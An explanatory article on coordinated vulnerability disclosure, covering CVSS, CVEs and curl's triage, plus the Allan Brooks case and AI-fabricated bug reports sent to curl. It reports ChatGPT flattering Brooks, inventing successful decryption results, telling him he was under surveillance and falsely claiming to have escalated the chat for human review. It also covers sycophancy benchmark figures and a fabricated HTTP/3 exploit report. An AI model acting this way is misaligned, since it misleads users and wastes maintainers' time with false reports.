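# How AI assistants should respond to users who believe they have found a critical security flaw

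## How a suspected flaw is checked, reported and fixed

Some software flaws let strangers read, change or stop things they should have no access to. Over several decades, programmers and security researchers have settled on a way to handle these flaws. Whoever finds one privately tells the people who can fix it, and the public learns the details once a fix exists. AI assistants are now often involved at the very start of this process, when people show them code, describe something alarming and ask whether it is as bad as it looks. Some of these suspected flaws are serious, many are ordinary programming mistakes, and some exist only in text that an assistant wrote.

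When a user writes, "I have found a hole that could take down the internet," the assistant has that sentence and whatever the user pasted under it, perhaps thirty lines of code, an error log or an essay. If it can run programs, it may also have the result of running the code. It cannot tell from the pasted material whether the code matches the version people actually use, who can reach the machine it runs on, whether the maintainers already know, or whether the user had permission to look.

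The sentence also contains two claims, that a flaw exists and that its effect would be enormous. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports between finders and software makers, tells its analysts to judge such claims separately. According to its *Report Validation*, a report can be right about the flaw and wrong about the damage, though analysts should be more sceptical the more extreme the stated damage is. An absurd prediction is therefore no reason to ignore the code analysis.

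### Bugs and vulnerabilities

The distinction that settles most cases is between a vulnerability, which gives an attacker an ability they are not supposed to have, and a plain bug, which is a real defect that gives an attacker nothing. Two lines of Python are enough to show it:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

The programmer meant this function to open files in only one folder. But two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so a caller who passes `../secrets/passwords.txt` gets a file from a different folder. Anyone can confirm this defect in a minute.

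If Anna runs the function in a small tool on her own computer, under her own account, she can pass it the odd file name and see the password file. This is an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, because the tool runs with her permissions and can only open files she could already open in a text editor. The same function becomes a security flaw behind a web page where any visitor can choose the file name, because a stranger can then read the server's password file.

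The code is identical in both cases, but the trust boundary differs. This is the line between what an attacker controls and what the system must protect from them. On the web page the file name crosses that line, while in Anna's tool it stays on her side. A project can record where it draws the line in a threat model, a statement of which attackers and misuses it defends against. The developers of Anna's tool might write that they trust whoever sits at the keyboard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the same idea. Their *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of their standard 29147, defines a vulnerability as behaviour that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". The policy may be implicit because a small project never wrote it down, and the finder then has to work out what the developers meant to promise.

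To apply this, an analyst reading a report can ask CERT/CC's question about the attacker, "What do they get that they didn't already have?" CERT/CC gives the example of a report that assumes the attacker already has system privileges. Someone with those privileges can do a great deal of harm anyway, so the reporter has to explain what the flaw adds. If a report is accurate but has no security consequence, CERT/CC classes it as a bug report and leaves it out of the vulnerability process. The classification can change even if the code doesn't. If a company wraps Anna's tool in a web service, strangers will supply the names, and the company will have a vulnerability regardless of what the tool's developers intended.

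### Reproducers, severity and CVEs

A reproducer is code, or a list of steps, that triggers the problem so that someone else can confirm it. For the function above, one line that calls it with the odd name and prints the result is enough. CERT/CC treats a report as credible when the vendor, or an analyst independent of both the vendor and the reporter, confirms the flaw. If neither has confirmed it, the analyst looks for signs that make the report more credible, such as specific versions, a described attack and working steps, and signs that make it less credible, such as vague preconditions, misused technical terms, raw output from a testing tool and a video in place of a written account. Bad grammar does not count against a report, because many reporters write in a second language.

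CERT/CC's *Technical Analysis* describes basic validation as judging whether a report is credible and setting up a test environment and test scenario that fit it; debugging and the search for a root cause can come later. An assistant that can run code can therefore do a useful share of the validation. But a successful test confirms only the behavior it tested. For example, calling `read_report` in a sandbox can show that the function returns the wrong file, but not that a stranger can choose the name passed to it in the finished product.

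Once a flaw has passed that test, someone has to rate its severity, which many projects do as low, medium, high or critical. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses similar ratings based on a score from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what they can do with it. Under version 3.1, the web-page case above scores 7.5 because an attacker can easily reach it over the network without logging in or needing anyone's help, and it exposes secrets but doesn't let anyone alter data or stop the service. If only an administrator can choose the file name, the score falls to 4.9, which is medium, but a pasted function often doesn't show who can choose it.

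In its *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, invites finders to estimate a CVSS severity score themselves but warns that the maintainers, who know the code, may revise it. Any score from the finder or the finder's assistant is therefore provisional.

A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, so that everyone discussing or fixing it knows they mean the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVEs, each within its own scope. MITRE, which administers the scheme, is the authority of last resort for open-source software. OpenSSF advises finders to request a CVE after they have told the maintainer and before anything becomes public, preferably together with the maintainer. Having a CVE does not mean a flaw is severe, since low-severity flaws get them too.

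### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing the details on an agreed schedule. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person usually does both. The vendor makes or maintains the product and may be a multinational or a single volunteer. Deployers install the fix. A coordinator steps in when contact fails or when a flaw affects many vendors.

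No one needs credentials to report a suspected flaw, even one they believe could take down the internet. ISO/IEC list amateurs, hobbyists and end-users among possible reporters and set "no special requirements" for the role.

Two ISO/IEC standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's contact with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the investigation and repair in between. Both are under revision, and the working draft of the new 30111, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, widens the intended audience from vendors to anyone who handles vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts issued the most recent official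 guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They wrote it for software manufacturers and online services, and acknowledged that expectations differ for open-source maintainers. Robinson, Vasquez and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination is Key! The OpenSSF’s CVD Guide for Finders*, introduced OpenSSF's guide for people who find flaws.

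That person first has to find out where to send the report. CERT/CC's *Reporting* advises anyone who learns of an apparently unfixed vulnerability to tell the vendor, rather than assume the vendor already knows. Open-source projects often keep a contact and instructions in a file named SECURITY.md beside their code. Websites can offer a security.txt file, in a standard format that both people and programs can read, and CISA and its partners recommend that they do. If neither file exists, OpenSSF suggests asking for a security contact on the public issue tracker, writing to the most active contributors, trying the foundation that hosts the project or the companies that build on it, and turning to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. None of these messages should describe the flaw until a private channel is open. An anxious user can easily get this wrong by posting the full details on the issue tracker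 as a report, which makes the flaw public.

The report should let the maintainer reproduce the problem. OpenSSF asks for the product and the versions the finder believes are vulnerable, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the lines of code at fault, the root cause if known, the impact, and any suggested fix. It also asks whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether the finder has told other people, and whether the finder faces a deadline such as a conference talk. Finders often can't answer several of these questions, and should write "I don't know" when they can't. An assistant drafting the report can fill these gaps with plausible text, which makes the maintainer's work harder even though the report looks better. CISA and its partners say a vendor's published policy should set out the minimum contents of a report and describe an ideal one, with a proof of concept cut down to its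 essentials, a written explanation and an assessment of impact.

The same policy should tell finders how far they may go in testing. CISA and its partners want it to allow a broad range of methods, but only as much exploitation as is needed to confirm the flaw. They suggest that it prohibit copying or deleting data, and they urge vendors to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Not every vendor has made that promise, and testing someone else's live system without it can expose the finder to legal action.

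The recipient then acknowledges the report. CISA and its partners propose doing this within two to three business days, through a channel separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally leak it. A volunteer project may take longer; OpenSSF reminds finders that most open-source projects have only one or two developers, who are often unpaid. An already alarmed user may need to hear that an acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived, not that the flaw exists.

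The receiver then validates the report. CERT/CC first checks whether it is in scope, because a report about someone else's product should be forwarded rather than tested. It then assesses credibility, followed by priority. It tells analysts to start by believing the reporter and look for reasons not to, because "occasionally doing a bit of extra work on a bad report" is better than turning away a true one. This argument holds as long as bad reports are occasional. It was written for coordinators with professional staff, and it is weaker for a few volunteers who receive bad reports every week.

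CERT/CC advises receivers who reject a report to summarise their analysis and allow for an appeal. If maintainers do not consider a report a security issue, OpenSSF advises the finder to ask why and to check that the report explained what an attacker could ultimately do if the code were left unchanged. Some reports leave this out, and others describe behaviour that an attacker could not exploit.

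If the flaw is real, the vendor writes a fix. CISA and its partners recommend showing the fix to the finder, who can test whether it works. They also want developers to search for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The agencies do not assume that a longer embargo is safer, because attackers may find the flaw independently and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. Some finders set a date on which they will publish regardless, mainly in case the vendor never answers.

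Publication ends the embargo. The vendor issues an advisory that names the affected versions, describes the flaw and the remedy, and gives the CVE identifier, usually with credit to the finder. The flaw remains on every machine without the update, so CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase.

### One report at curl

ISO/IEC concede that no single process can suit every disclosure, and projects adapt the sequence to their means. One example is curl, a free tool and software library for transferring data over networks. It is built into a very wide range of other products, and a small group of maintainers looks after its security. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's lead developer, describes the route a report took there in September 2025.

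The finder submitted each report through HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports, where only the finder and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Three or four reports arrived each week, and on average someone replied within the hour. Several team members then examined the claim, ran any reproducer and asked the finder questions. This took anywhere from hours to days. They dismissed most reports quickly. If a report described an ordinary bug, they moved the discussion to the public bug tracker because it no longer needed to be secret. A small fraction of the reports turned out to describe vulnerabilities.

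For those, the team and the finder worked out together what triggered the flaw and what it could lead to, agreed on one of the four severity words, and drafted a first patch, partly to test whether they had understood the problem. Of about eighty vulnerabilities the project had confirmed over about five years, Stenberg counted two that rated above medium. The software runs almost everywhere, so that figure is a reason for caution about a claim that a flaw could take down the internet, though it does not rule the claim out.

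The timing depended on the flaw's rating. Curl published a release every eight weeks, and unless a flaw was serious, the team held its announcement for the next one. If the team confirmed a medium flaw just after a release, for example, the announcement was 56 days away. The team added the fix to the public code early so that it could be tested, but didn't mention security. About a week before the release, it privately warned the distributors of open-source operating systems so that they could prepare their own updates. On day 56, it published everything at once. For a high or critical flaw, the team kept the fix out of the public code until roughly 48 hours before the release. It could not wait longer because curl's whole testing system runs on public code.

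Publishing a fix without explaining it carries some risk, because a patient attacker who reads every change might work out what one of them repairs. The curl team accepted that risk for low- and medium-severity flaws in return for weeks of testing. This practice differs from the "silent fix" that CISA and its partners tell vendors to avoid, in which the vendor repairs a vulnerability and never mentions it, so users have no particular reason to update. Curl later published an advisory that explained the flaw in full, identifying the change that introduced it, the change that removed it, the affected versions, and the people who deserved credit. Curl issues its own CVE identifiers, so no outside body had to approve one.

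After the release, the team closed the HackerOne report and made it public, as it did with every report, valid or not. The finder of a confirmed vulnerability could then claim a reward from the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate fund that paid according to severity. This gave finders a financial reason to argue for a higher rating.

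## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: an alarm over a flaw that did not exist

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, mistakenly came to believe that he had found a way to break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and he tried to warn the authorities. He had only ChatGPT to check his claim, whereas at curl several people examine a claim before anyone acts on it.

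Brooks later gave journalists his whole conversation history, so the case is unusually well documented. The fullest account is *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of an August 2025 *New York Times* investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives most of the dates.

### Three weeks in May 2025

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and by midnight the conversation had led to a theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy," and cited Leonardo da Vinci as another man without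 a formal education.

ChatGPT named the theory chronoarithmics. It proposed applying it first to the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items to pack under a weight limit, and then to cryptography. It wrote programs and said they had cracked industry-standard encryption. It then urged Brooks to alert Public Safety Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the US National Security Agency. On 15 May he sent officials disclosure packages that ChatGPT had prepared, and he wrote to cryptography experts on LinkedIn. He also called the cyber security centre and insisted that the person who answered write down his message.

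Almost nobody replied. By 17 May ChatGPT was telling Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains before going out. The theory's supposed uses grew to include a levitation machine and a decoded signal from aliens. On 24 May Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him the discovery was almost certainly false, and he stopped believing in it within the hour.

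Hill and Freedman count about 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, while Milton's dates give 19 days. Brooks wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Brooks often doubted the claim. He asked ChatGPT, which had made it, for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

### Where a different reply was possible

The theory was vague from the start. The journalists showed it to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who said it blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. An assistant could have asked Brooks for a definition, and for one calculation in which chronoarithmics gave a better answer than ordinary methods. The knapsack problem was a good test because standard programs for it already exist. Brooks's old laptop spent hours running code for the problem, and he could have run a standard program on the same items and compared the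 results.

According to Hill and Freedman, ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack encryption. When these made little headway, it reported successes that had not happened. Brooks had no training in programming and couldn't tell real results from invented ones. A program can print "key recovered" only because its author typed that line, or because it "attacks" a key that it generated itself and still holds in memory. Tao said that language models often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify something. ChatGPT should have told Brooks that the programs had broken nothing so far, and then suggested a test that did not depend on ChatGPT's word.

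A friend could easily have run such a test. The friend would create a new key pair on their own computer, using ordinary encryption software and the algorithm Brooks believed he had broken, and encrypt a random 32-digit number. They would send Brooks the encrypted file and the public key, but keep the private key and the number secret. Brooks would then have to recover the number, with any help ChatGPT could give. The chance of guessing it would be one in 10<sup>32</sup>, so one correct answer would justify calling in an expert, and the friend could check it without knowing any mathematics. The key would need to be of normal length, because anyone can break the tiny keys in textbook exercises, and the number could never appear in the chat.

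After announcing a success, ChatGPT told Brooks that "the implications are real and urgent" and that he should not walk away, according to parts of the transcript obtained by CTV News. This was a claim about damage, which CERT/CC judges separately from the flaw itself, and it would have no support until somebody decrypted something. A sound reply would have been that the test would take an afternoon and that waiting would put nobody in more danger. ChatGPT could also have told him to eat and sleep first, since he was doing little of either while spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT.

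In one LinkedIn message, Brooks said that his system had "successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", which are designed to withstand quantum computers. If it had, he should have told the algorithms' designers and the standards body that published them, or a coordinator who could reach them privately. Announcing it to a string of strangers would have been reckless. But he had no reproducer, so he had no report to send to anyone. ChatGPT wrote the packages anyway, and a polished document with invented results takes up its reader's time, as curl's maintainers were finding that same year.

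ChatGPT also suggested that Brooks call himself an independent researcher on LinkedIn so that people would take him seriously. The title was untrue, and he did not need one to report a flaw.

Hill and Freedman report that Brooks received only one response, from a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. Milton describes a cryptography expert, possibly the same person, who sent Brooks puzzles to crack with his theory and then stopped writing. The puzzles were in effect the decryption test, set by a qualified stranger, so the right advice was to work on nothing else until he had solved them or failed to.

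ChatGPT instead explained that the other recipients were not answering because his findings were so serious. When Brooks wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it replied that at least one security agency probably already had him under "passive surveillance". It had no way of knowing this. Silence is very weak evidence either way, because recipients may find a message implausible or never open it, and people who report real flaws can go unanswered too. An assistant can help by getting the user to decide in advance what would count against the claim. Brooks might have agreed, for example, to stop writing to agencies if the puzzles were still unsolved by the end of the week.

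On 13 May Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. Both were true, but ChatGPT denied them at length. It could have replied that it had no way to settle the question from inside the same conversation, and that he should take the programs to someone who had not been part of it. Four friends who saw screenshots were enthusiastic, and some of them came to believe in the discovery too. But his brother told him to snap out of it, and ChatGPT then wrote Brooks a long message on why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

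Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the journalists, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The advice to rest and to run an outside test is right in both cases, so an assistant does not have to decide between them.

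### Why Gemini's answer broke the belief

Brooks had tried Gemini once before. Milton reports that it told him then that, if chronoarithmics were viable, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". That answer did not address whether chronoarithmics was viable. On 24 May he opened a new chat. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so this time he described the framework as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He asked about the benchmarks ChatGPT said it had run, and Gemini replied that ChatGPT was only producing text that sounded correct. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's messages into the other, until ChatGPT conceded.

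Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and had each model write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they came in. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. This suggests that Gemini was not generally more sceptical than ChatGPT. The journalists attribute its verdict of 24 May to the fresh start, because Gemini received the whole far-fetched scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped to build it piece by piece.

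Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who base each line on the scene so far. That would explain why Brooks's 50 requests for a reality check in the same conversation did not work.

A fresh start was probably not enough, given how Gemini had answered the leading question. Brooks changed the model, the history and the wording at once, so we can't separate their effects. His case still suggests how to ask for a second opinion. The user should open a new conversation and switch off any memory feature, since ChatGPT's memory carried details from old chats into new ones. The question should be neutral and narrow. "Does this program recover a key it was not given?" is better than "Have I broken encryption?", and the user should leave out who wrote the program and what they hope to hear.

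Gemini did not test the claim either. It based its estimate on how implausible the story was, so it might well have given the same estimate for a true but astonishing discovery described the same way. A second model's doubt is a good reason to stop sending emails and run the decryption test, but it cannot replace the test.

### Adler's analysis, OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, obtained the chats and studied them in full. Nolan (2025) describes his findings in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages for particular behaviours, on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged 83 per cent of the messages for over-validating Brooks, according to the legal complaint quoted by CTV News. Milton reports that they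 also flagged 86 per cent for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for affirming that Brooks was unique.

These automated labels cover only one conversation, so we can't infer from them how ChatGPT treated other users, but they show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the pattern. Adler complains that nothing in the company's safety process acted on the signal.

Adler's other finding, that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have escalated the conversation, is more relevant to security reports. After Brooks stopped believing in his discovery, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The messages were so convincing that Adler asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left the company, and OpenAI confirmed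 that it had not.

Brooks did not rely on ChatGPT's claim to have sent a report and wrote to OpenAI himself. If a user who had found a real vulnerability had believed such a claim, the flaw would have stayed open while the user waited for an answer. An assistant should therefore say it has sent a report only if it has a tool that sends reports and can show the result, such as a ticket number. Otherwise it should tell users plainly that it is up to them to send the report.

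OpenAI's support desk first sent Brooks generic replies, some of them about personalisation settings. Eventually an agent wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". In August 2025 the company announced better detection of distress and reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks's exchanges were with an earlier version of ChatGPT.

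In November 2025 Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, in one of seven cases filed together. He alleges that they rushed GPT-4o, the model behind his conversations, to market with inadequate safety testing and made it addictive and sycophantic by design. He seeks damages, warning labels, an independent monitor, and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking". It had not filed a defence when Milton wrote in March 2026, so no court had yet tested the allegations.

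### How often models reinforce false discoveries

Other users have had similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, and two of the users felt they had to bring their discoveries to authorities such as the media, security bodies or scientific institutions. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of the labels. According to those labels, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. Because the researchers sought out users who had been harmed, the study describes how such conversations go but can't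 show how common they are.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. An assistant should therefore not assume that every user excited about a flaw is another Brooks. But the paper also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Developers use these ratings in training, which can teach a model to confirm users' claimed discoveries.

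The best test of newer models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), replays real harmful conversations. It divides logs from 18 users into 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply, which was left out of later tests. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies for 16 behaviours. Three of them match what happened to Brooks: endorsing a delusion, declaring the user's ideas hugely significant, and misstating what the chatbot can do, which covers invented tests and escalations. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each one.

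| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims grand significance | Misstates its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.3 |

By spring 2026, the behaviour had become rare in one leading model but was still frequent in others. The rates are high partly because the researchers picked the worst stretches of conversation, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. They may also be too low for a case like Brooks's. GPT-4o did much better in the replay than in the original chats, partly because of how the researchers chose the stretches, but perhaps also because the replay left out memory and other features of the live product.

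When the researchers included 100 more messages of earlier conversation before a stretch of the chat, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies also rose by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how much of the same behaviour the earlier messages contained. The starting rate was 15.6 per cent across the four behaviours they class as delusional. Brooks's history ran to more than 5,000 exchanges. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before it replied made no statistically clear difference.

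### The risk of dismissing a real find

A model trained never to encourage users like Brooks might also turn away someone who has found a real flaw. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this by asking four small open models factual questions. When a model answered correctly, they pushed back without giving a reason and counted how often it gave in. When it answered incorrectly, they supplied a note with real evidence and counted how often it corrected itself. A good model rarely gives in to pushback without a reason and often corrects itself when given evidence.

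Training models not to give in often made them worse at correcting themselves in response to evidence. In the worst case, Llama-3.1 on a fact-checking dataset, giving in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but correction fell by 53.7. Training for both goals together did better, though every model still showed the trade-off on at least one dataset. Before any of this training, all four models corrected themselves less often when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion than when it was presented as a reference, by 7 to 15 points on average. A user explaining their own discovery is at the same disadvantage. An assistant can make up for some of this by asking for the code and its output, which it can judge without relying on the user's word.

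*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar effect. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of correct answers that a simulated user offered. The user gave no evidence and added "I am not sure", so some reluctance was reasonable. Still, training the models to reason about their uncertainty brought acceptance to between 64.8 and 79.6 per cent while keeping their resistance to pressure.

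The conflict may arise partly because the models had to answer briefly. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough room to reason, the two separate and self-correction becomes the larger effect. However, extra reasoning did little for GPT-5.4 in the replayed delusions. Leaving a story that has been growing for weeks is a different task from disputing one factual answer, and starting a new conversation seems a better remedy for it than more reasoning.

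The decryption test can also fail people who are right, because some weaknesses make an algorithm easier to attack in theory but leave its messages unreadable in practice. Someone who fails the test should therefore stop treating the flaw as an emergency and stop messaging the NSA, but if they can write the argument down precisely, a cryptographer should still read it.

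## curl to January 2026: reports of invented flaws

On 4 May 2025, someone using the name evilginx warned curl's security team that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. The report included attack code, debugger output and advice on defence, but the flaw did not exist. Fabricated reports like this one wore down curl's maintainers for about two years, until they stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that such reports were no longer a problem at curl by April 2026. The older ones are still worth studying because curl published them, so anyone can see where a simple check would have stopped them.

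### Inside one fabricated report

The report concerned HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, which carries several files at once in numbered streams. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a server could send curl 8.13.0 an instruction making stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. This would supposedly make curl overwrite its own memory and crash, or perhaps run the attacker's code. The report named the function at fault, `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and supplied a patch that would let a test server send the circular instruction. It also showed a debugger halting at the crash, with part of the processor's memory full of the value 41, the code for the letter A, which the server had sent in bulk. To a programmer this looks like strong evidence, because it means the attacker's data has reached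 a place only the program should control.

The function does not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides by Stenberg (2026), lists the debugger session, the crash and the memory contents as inventions too. Stenberg had told an audience in February that he "wasted far too much time" on the report, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

An assistant with access to the code could have found most of this out in minutes:

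- **The function.** A search for its name takes seconds and finds nothing. The first part of the name belongs to ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so the assistant should search that code too.
- **The debugger session.** Its first command tells the debugger to stop at the missing function. A real debugger would have answered that it knew no such function.
- **The patch.** Its header announces nine new lines and only five follow. The report's own installation command, `git apply`, rejects a patch whose line counts are wrong.
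- **The protocol.** Streams could depend on one another in HTTP/2, but the published HTTP/3 standard dropped that feature, so there is nothing to form a circle.

The crash also appears under the heading "Expected Output". Somebody who had run the attack would have had actual output to paste.

A search settles less when the report is about code that exists. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a December 2023 report that curl's WebSocket code could write past the end of a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and the user who sent it had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. An assistant would have needed to work out how long the input could be when it reached the buffer, and whether an earlier line already limited it. It could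 also have built curl with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, and sent the input that supposedly caused the overflow. The assistant has to run this test on curl's own code. A later report, which Stenberg publicly listed as fabricated, mentioned AddressSanitizer output in its title.

Stenberg asked the WebSocket reporter where exactly the overflow happened. A reader of his article noticed that one answer began, "Certainly! Let me elaborate". More questions brought more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but could not be sure. By 2026 he had seen enough such replies to describe them as long and friendly, with an apology for the misunderstanding followed by a switch to a different claim. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) calls the person who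 passes on these replies "just a copy-and-paste proxy".

The HTTP/3 report was similar. In an analysis that a forum user reposted in reply to truthfultemporarily, Harry Sintonen wrote that the reporter answered challenges by pointing to older or newer versions of the software and citing code changes that did not exist. Such an answer takes seconds to generate, but the maintainer has to search the code again to refute it. When a user pastes in a maintainer's question, the assistant should therefore recheck the code before writing anything. If it can't find the line the maintainer is asking about, it should tell the user that the report was wrong and draft a one-sentence withdrawal.

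### What the reports cost

Curl started its bug bounty in April 2019. The programme paid more than 100,000 dollars in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). The average of a little over 1,100 dollars each is low for software that runs in billions of devices, and the greater burden was on the maintainers' time.

By January 2024, curl had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them, about 15 per cent. Another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg found that about 5 per cent of that year's reports had proved genuine by early July. He classed about 20 per cent as AI slop. AI slop can't explain the whole fall, since adding that much to the earlier mix would have lowered the confirmed share only to about 12 per cent. Stenberg was also receiving more of what he called "human slop", though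 he often suspected that a model had written that too. In February 2026 he put the AI share at 30 to 70 per cent and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, each spending between 30 minutes and three hours. A report therefore took between one and a half and twelve hours of work in total, and eight had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. He works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so a single false alarm could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

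Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, gave a similar figure in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. "If it takes a maintainer two to eight hours of unbudgeted, unallocated time," he said, the work becomes a burden. Robinson was describing a hypothetical case, not a measurement. Both men's figures are estimates from experience, but they agree well enough to show that an assistant's five-minute search could save a maintainer hours of work.

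The length of reports also wasted the team's time. In December 2025 it received a 736-line report that needed only 20 lines, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. A long report can waste time even when the flaw is real, so an assistant should avoid adding background, risk summaries and defensive advice that the maintainer did not ask for.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, wrote that some described real bugs and took a long time to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. By then the team had received twenty reports in about two weeks, and he was already preparing to end the bounty.

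### What Stenberg tried

In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring every reporter to say whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect many questions to test whether they understood their own report. The rule worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. This was predictable, because they could avoid the questions by lying, with no penalty. AI use was also a poor guide to a report's quality, since a reporter might have used a model to translate a true report into English, which Stenberg did not object to.

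He announced instant bans in the same post. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report. Neither measure deters someone who can open a new account the next day. Most of the pressure also came from the number of different people reporting, so banning one person made little difference.

Public ridicule was somewhat more effective. Curl already published its closed reports, and Stenberg collected the worst in a list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which included 36 reports by November 2025. In the February talk that Brockmeier covered, he said shaming had worked to some degree. It could deter people who followed curl or cared about their reputation in the field, but a newcomer whose chatbot had just reported a critical flaw had probably never seen the list.

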